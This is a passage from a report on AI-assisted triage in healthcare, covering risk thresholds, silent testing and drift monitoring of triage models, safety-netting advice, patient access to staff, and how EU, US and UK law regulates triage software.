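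Staff already make such adjustments informally. At one practice, Brenman and colleagues watched a triage doctor give a frequent caller a later appointment than the next available one because the doctor hoped she would learn to manage her own wellbeing. Staff accounts in *Access to general practice appointments and sustainable change* describe practices switching off online triage outside office hours, partly for safety and partly to limit demand. Staff in *Challenges to quality in contemporary, hybrid general practice* argued that if demand went unchecked, urgent problems would be overlooked among the many requests.

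These decisions can be reasonable, but nobody can review a threshold that the doctor hasn't recorded. In its 2022 report, HSIB suggests that health service leaders should understand and state how their tolerance of risk changes in a crisis. A triage service could do the same by deciding in advance on a separate threshold for crowded periods and recording when it applies.

A review by Ashour and El-Banna (2026) includes a modelled scenario in which AI-assisted triage in an emergency department leads to 12 to 38 fewer missed critical cases and 45 to 120 more false alarms per 10,000 visits. These figures depend on assumptions about thresholds and how common critical illness is, and were not observed in a working department.

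A department with 300 arrivals a day reaches 10,000 visits in about 33 days. In the scenario, staff would deal with one to four extra false alarms a day and recognise one more critically ill patient every one to three days. Pairing the two low estimates and the two high ones gives three or four extra false alarms for each additional patient recognised. That is a good exchange if a false alarm takes five minutes of a nurse's time, but less clearly so if it occupies the last resuscitation bay.

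### Safeguards around the model

Before launch, a service can run a model silently, so that it processes live cases but nobody sees its answers. The Copenhagen and Kenyan trials did this in their control groups. Silent running tests the model on late entries, missing fields and local abbreviations without letting wrong answers affect anyone's care.

Silent running is less good at measuring rare errors. If a service has 100 patients a day and 1% have an emergency, four weeks of silent running will include about 28 emergencies. If the model misses three of them, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 28%. Silent running also cannot show how staff or patients would respond to the model's advice.

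After launch, the service has to watch for drift of the kind found in the Perth hospital's records. It can track how often each field is blank, how often patients report each red flag and how many patients receive each disposition. A sudden rise in reports of one symptom may come from an outbreak, a reworded question or a phrase that patients have learned to use.

A service can use linked hospital records to check whether those changes matter. Suppose it gives 10,000 people low-urgency advice each month, and hospitals normally admit 3.8% of them soon afterwards, the rate in Yorkshire. Chance alone would rarely move the monthly total of 380 admissions by more than about 40. If the total reached 450, the service should review a sample of the cases, because its patients may be sicker or its advice may have become less safe.

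Patients' conditions change while they wait, so a single assessment is not enough. A department can measure vital signs again in its waiting room, and a telephone service can ring back the patients at greatest risk. Software should also treat a second contact as new information. The men in the 2022 investigation contacted NHS 111 repeatedly, and the patient with skin cancer wrote again because the problem was getting worse. A model that assesses each message separately would miss this pattern of repeated contact.

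Advice on when to return, which clinicians call safety netting, protects patients whose first assessment was wrong. It matters especially at NHS 111, where call handlers do not usually have the patient's medical history. The Covid-19 script, for example, told callers waiting for further assessment to ring 999 if they became too breathless to speak in sentences. But the government was also telling people with suspected Covid-19 to stay at home, which may have discouraged some from seeking help as they deteriorated. HSIB suggests reviewing the wording of such advice to make sure it does not deter seriously ill people from calling back.

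Patients need to be able to reach a person. Turner and colleagues advise practices to keep alternatives to online booking, let staff complete the online form by telephone and avoid prioritising people who use the online tool. In one practice that Brenman and colleagues observed, an older man who spoke little English could not make the receptionist understand him. He repeated the name of a care coordinator who came from his home country and knew his complex needs, and the coordinator arranged for him to be seen immediately. An online form would probably not have conveyed the problem.

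Talking to patients also helps staff correct misunderstandings. In *Patient safety practices in an innovative digital landscape*, Swedish healthcare professionals described using video calls to rephrase questions that patients had already answered on a form, because people understood the fixed wording in different ways. Their accounts do not show how many errors the calls prevented. Such calls also take up much of the time that automated triage is meant to save.

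### What the law requires

The EU AI Act lists systems that triage emergency patients or classify emergency calls as high-risk. Its definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. The Act therefore covers a learned model but may not cover a simple question tree that does the same job.

The Act requires developers of high-risk systems to test them, provide for human oversight and make them resilient to errors that arise when people interact with them. It allows real-world testing, with safeguards that include participants' consent, but does not require it. These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists by name, including emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products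 such as medical devices. Some triage software may belong to both groups.

In the United States, federal law exempts some software from medical device rules if it supports health professionals who can independently review the reasons for its recommendations. The exemption does not cover software that advises patients directly, but whether a chatbot counts as a device still depends largely on what its maker says it is for. In its guidance, the Food and Drug Administration recommends testing a device with representative users when mistakes in using it could cause serious harm. These tests examine whether people can use the device safely, but they need not track whether patients reached the right care. Many devices also reach the market because they are similar to an existing one, often without a new clinical trial.

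British rules likewise depend on the product's intended purpose. Makers of medical devices must produce a clinical evaluation, but they can sometimes use existing evidence instead of a new study with patients. Makers of devices in the lowest risk class can generally declare their own compliance. In Great Britain, manufacturers must also monitor their devices in use and report serious incidents. Yet national bodies and academics told HSSIB that it was often unclear whether software counted as a medical device, and software outside the rules may receive less scrutiny.

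None of these legal systems has a general requirement for a trial in which patients describe their own symptoms to a triage model and researchers check where they go for care. A developer can therefore meet the rules without knowing how the public will use its product.

The British government plans to add an AI feature for non-urgent enquiries to the NHS App by 2028, according to Pulse. RAND Europe's *Using AI to support triage and navigation in the NHS* describes an ongoing evaluation with the University of Oxford. The evaluation examines how AI triage is working in the NHS, how services monitor it and how practices could connect it safely to the app.
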